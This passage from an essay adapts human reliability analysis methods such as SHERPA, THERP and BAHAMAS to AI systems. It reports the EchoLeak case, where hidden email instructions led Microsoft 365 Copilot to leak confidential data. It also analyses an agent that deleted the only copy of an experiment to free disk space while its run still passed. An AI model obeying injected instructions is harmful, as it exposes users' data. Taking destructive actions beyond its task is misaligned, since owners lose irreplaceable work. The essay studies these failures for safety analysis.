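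Ezell and colleagues met the same difficulty in the only case they worked through, EchoLeak. This weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. The researchers couldn't tell which from public information, and they list the logs and reasoning traces an investigator would need to find out. They did not test whether different investigators would classify the same incident the same way, and their scheme does not produce error probabilities.

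### Looking behind the machine

Missy Cummings, who added expertise to Rasmussen's three levels, also adapted Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up. Reason's layers concern people and organisations. Her *A Taxonomy for AI Hazard Analysis* (2024) adds layers for the oversight, design, maintenance and testing of AI. She recommends using both sets when a person and an AI system share a task, as in a car with automated driver assistance.

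Suppose such a car brakes hard for a shadow. Using the four functions, an investigator would record an error of observation or understanding. Using Cummings's layers, the investigator would also ask whether the developer had tested the car on shadows and who had approved the software. The investigator can answer these questions even if nobody can explain what happened inside the model.

Cummings illustrates the taxonomy with real accidents. These examples show that investigators can use it to describe past accidents, which is a weaker test than predicting where the next one will occur.

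### A consultancy's extension of SHERPA

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, dates from 1986. The analyst breaks a task into steps, considers how each could fail, and looks for conditions that make failure more likely. In *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a blog post from the consultancy Human Reliability, Dominic Furniss proposes extending SHERPA to people and AI systems that work together.

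The first change is to the task breakdown. In a conventional analysis, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. In the extended version, the AI system monitors the reading, alerts the operator and recommends an action. The operator confirms or overrides the recommendation, the AI system makes the adjustment, and the operator and supervisor check the result. The three original steps become seven, and errors can now also occur at each handover between person and machine.

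Furniss also adds failure types for the AI system, such as miscalculation, misidentification and invented information, and for the people around it, such as trusting a wrong recommendation or losing the skill to take over. He adds conditions too, including how rarely the system needs human action and how hard it is to resume control.

He recommends studying how people really work before automating anything. He found that experienced nurses in intensive care units sometimes broke hospital rules by giving urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available. An AI system designed around the written rules might stop nurses from doing this and delay treatment.

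The list of AI failures needs clearer definitions before anyone can use it to count failures. A face scanner that fails on darker skin could go under either "training bias", which is a cause, or "misidentification", which is an outcome. Furniss's example of a hallucination is an AI system that was asked for patterns in accident reports and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents in which the equipment merely had glass parts. Those reports existed, so the system misclassified them rather than making them up.

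The post reports no test of the extended method and gives no error probabilities. Furniss, who works for the consultancy that offers SHERPA analyses, says he drafted the post with the help of Claude, an AI assistant.

### Counting the developers' errors

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Pittsburgh applied THERP to the people who specify and write software. In *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2021) reason that software does exactly what its design makes it do, so if it fails, somebody made an error while specifying or writing it. Their method, BAHAMAS, uses THERP to estimate the probability of such errors and a Bayesian network to combine these estimates into a probability that the software contains a fault.

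A fault causes a failure only in certain circumstances, so the method needs a second number, φ:

software failure probability = probability of faults × φ

Shorthill and colleagues find φ from existing safety software and apply it to a new system. Their example is a processor that should signal a reactor to shut down when sensor readings cross a limit. They had no public information about how its code was written.

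| | Existing safety software | New processor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error in setting requirements | 0.000304 | 0.000162 |
| Probability of error in developing the software | 0.00228 | 0.00221 |
| Probability that the software contains faults | 0.01285 | 0.01179 |
| Failure probability per demand | 0.000204 | 0.000187 |

Dividing the first failure probability by the first fault probability gives a φ of about 0.0159. Multiplying this by the new processor's fault probability gives 0.000187, or roughly one failure in 5,300 demands.

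THERP contributes less to this result than it seems to. Because φ comes from the same kind of calculation, doubling every human error probability in both columns would barely change the result. Only the ratio between the columns matters, and here it lowers the failure probability by about 8 per cent. The rest of the result comes from the record of existing software, which had no failures in 4,457 demands, and from an initial estimate based on an international safety standard. By the rule of three, the record alone rules out only failure probabilities above about 1 in 1,500.

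The example shows how to do the calculation, but Shorthill and colleagues didn't check the result against real failures. They acknowledge that the result still needs an uncertainty range and a comparison with another method. Idaho National Laboratory's documentation for the tool, *What Is BAHAMAS?*, describes a larger network that covers six stages of development, from concept to maintenance, and accounts for developers finding and removing defects.

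BAHAMAS also addresses copies that fail together. Shorthill and colleagues assume that 5 per cent of the processor's failures would affect every identical processor at once, which gives a probability of about 9 in a million that they all fail together. *An approach to modeling postulated software common cause failures* extends the method to different programs that share defects because their developers made the same errors.

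BAHAMAS suits the ordinary software around a language model, where a programmer's mistake might cause that software to cut an instruction from the context. It suits the model itself less well. The BAHAMAS network assumes that a part of the software contains a fault if and only if a developer made an error. A language model learns its behaviour from data, so it can give a wrong answer even if every developer did their work correctly.

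### Objections to the template

Some HRA specialists doubt that their methods can easily account for AI. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider AI systems that assist people or take over some of their tasks. An analyst using SPAR-H could include such a system under complexity, training, or ergonomics, which already covers software. In each case the analyst treats the AI system as part of the equipment around a person and still estimates the person's errors.

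An analyst could include an AI system under teamwork by treating it as a colleague, but Skogstad et al. thought in 2024 that this still sounded like science fiction. They note that once people no longer take any part in decisions, HRA has no human actions to assess. If analysts keep the present kind of method, Skogstad et al. would ideally have them create new task types and factors for AI, because the existing values were not set with AI in mind.

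Their other main objection is that an AI system has to keep learning to reach its full capabilities, so any analysis of it soon goes out of date. This applies less directly to a language model whose parameters stay fixed during use, because test results remain valid for the same version in the same setup. Once the developer changes either, the old catalogue entries describe only past behaviour.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a similar distinction between AI that has finished learning before use and AI that continues to learn. The roadmap also advises against personifying AI. The FAA wants people to treat it as a tool for which its designers and users remain responsible.

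That advice is a reason to avoid labels such as "the agent misunderstood", which can make a design fault sound like a lapse by an employee. An analyst can still record what the agent did. For example, "emailed customers although the instruction not to was in its context" can replace "misunderstood the instruction", and a second analyst can check it more easily.

Skogstad and colleagues are more optimistic about analysing past events, because the outcome and the behaviour of every system are then known. EchoLeak shows that this assumes too much when investigators lack the logs. Even a complete log doesn't show what inside the model produced the action.

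Recent work still tends to analyse the person in more detail than the machine. In 2026 Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, examined the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which a faulty sensor caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. They calculated that stress and poor attention raised the probability of one crew error, mishandling the control column, from 0.00029 to 0.0008. They gave no probability for the software, which followed fixed rules and wasn't AI in the modern sense. They conclude that researchers still need to define failure modes for AI systems and estimate how likely each one is.

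### Starting from software faults

One alternative is to drop the human template and build categories from the faults that developers report. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. They read a sample of 385, grouped similar faults into 34 types, and recorded each fault's symptoms and root cause.

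The most common root cause, at 28 per cent, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the format another required. The next, at 22 per cent, was a change in other software that the project relied on. Neither would be prominent in a list that started from human errors. A person can usually read a date in an unexpected format, but a program may stop.

Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 practitioners, who rated the fault types 3.97 out of 5 for relevance on average. 84 per cent said the list covered the faults they had met. The proposals based on human error have been tested less than this, though the survey tested whether developers recognise the categories rather than whether they can apply them consistently.

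The sample also influenced the categories. About 61 per cent of the faults came from frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents, and fewer than 10 per cent came from finished applications. Developers report a crash in a framework because they can fix it there. They are less likely to report that an agent made a poor decision while all the software worked. Some practitioners noticed such gaps and suggested adding errors of meaning and coordination problems between agents.

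Fault reports and the categories from human reliability analysis are most useful together. The reports help explain why a tool call failed, and the categories help describe an action that worked technically but should not have happened.

### One entry written out

The agent that ran out of disk space in the study by Rahman and colleagues took such an action. To make room for the project it was building, it cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment. The run counted as solved, but weeks of computation were gone. A catalogue entry for this case might look like this:

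| Field | Known or suspected | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Building a project, with freeing disk space as an added step | The benchmark and the exact instructions |
| Error form | Deletion of a directory that the task did not require the agent to delete | Whether the human labellers marked the step as wrong |
| Suspected mechanism | The agent chose by size and treated the directory as disposable | Whether it looked inside first, and what produced the choice |
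| Conditions | Full disk, ability to delete, no second copy | Length of the context, and any warning in the files or instructions |
| Rate and denominator | 17 data deletions in 2,518 runs of all kinds | How often agents ran short of disk space |
| Detection | The success check missed the loss, and a later reading of the run revealed it | Whether the agent ever noticed |
| Recovery | The agent completed the task but the data were lost | Whether anyone could repeat the experiment, and at what cost |
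| Model version | None given for this run | The model, its settings and the surrounding software |

The error form depends on how an error is defined. Deleting the experiment did not stop the agent from building the project, so the step may have passed as correct under Rahman and colleagues' definition. Human annotators marked 54 per cent of the unsafe actions in the audit as correct steps. Under Swain and Guttmann's definition, the deletion is an error if the computer's owner would not tolerate it, whether or not the build succeeds.

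The entry should count every time an agent deletes a directory without finding out what it contains, whether or not the deletion does harm, and should record separately what was lost. If the largest directory had held temporary files, the same choice would still have been an error, even though it did no harm.

The rate is the weakest field. Seventeen deletions in 2,518 runs is about 0.7 per 100 runs, but this is not an HEP, because most runs probably gave the agent no reason to delete anything. Suppose the disk filled up in 50 of the runs and the agent deleted something irreplaceable in five of those. The rate per run would be 0.2 per cent, but the error probability for agents facing a full disk, which is the figure an owner with a nearly full disk needs, would be 10 per cent.

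Restricting the count to successful runs doesn't solve the problem. The published figures imply that about 1,151 runs were solved, so the 3 to 14 that included an irreversible, destructive action make up 0.3 to 1.2 per cent. The search method adds further doubt, because the researchers describe using a keyword scan to find candidates but also report that a scan alone would have missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions.

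The mechanism is only a hypothesis. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the agent may not have looked at the contents (observation), may have wrongly taken them for temporary files (understanding), or may not have considered safer ways to free space (decision-making). Only the action function apparently worked, because the command did what the agent intended.

The published account omits the model version, but the original records may include it. If the run came from the software or computer-use data, the model was one of five. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model and system version, the settings that affect randomness, and the tools with their versions. They also want developers to keep complete logs for a time in case an investigator needs them. With those records, an analyst could fill in most of the last column.

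Finding the error rate and the mechanism would still require an experiment. A developer could recreate the full disk in a closed test environment and restart the agent 300 times from just before the deletion. In another 300 runs, the developer could add a note to the largest directory saying that it holds the only copy of an experiment. If the agent deleted the directory in 60 of the first set and 6 of the second, the error probabilities would be 20 and 2 per cent. The owner would then know that a note makes deletion less likely but doesn't prevent it, so a backup is still necessary.
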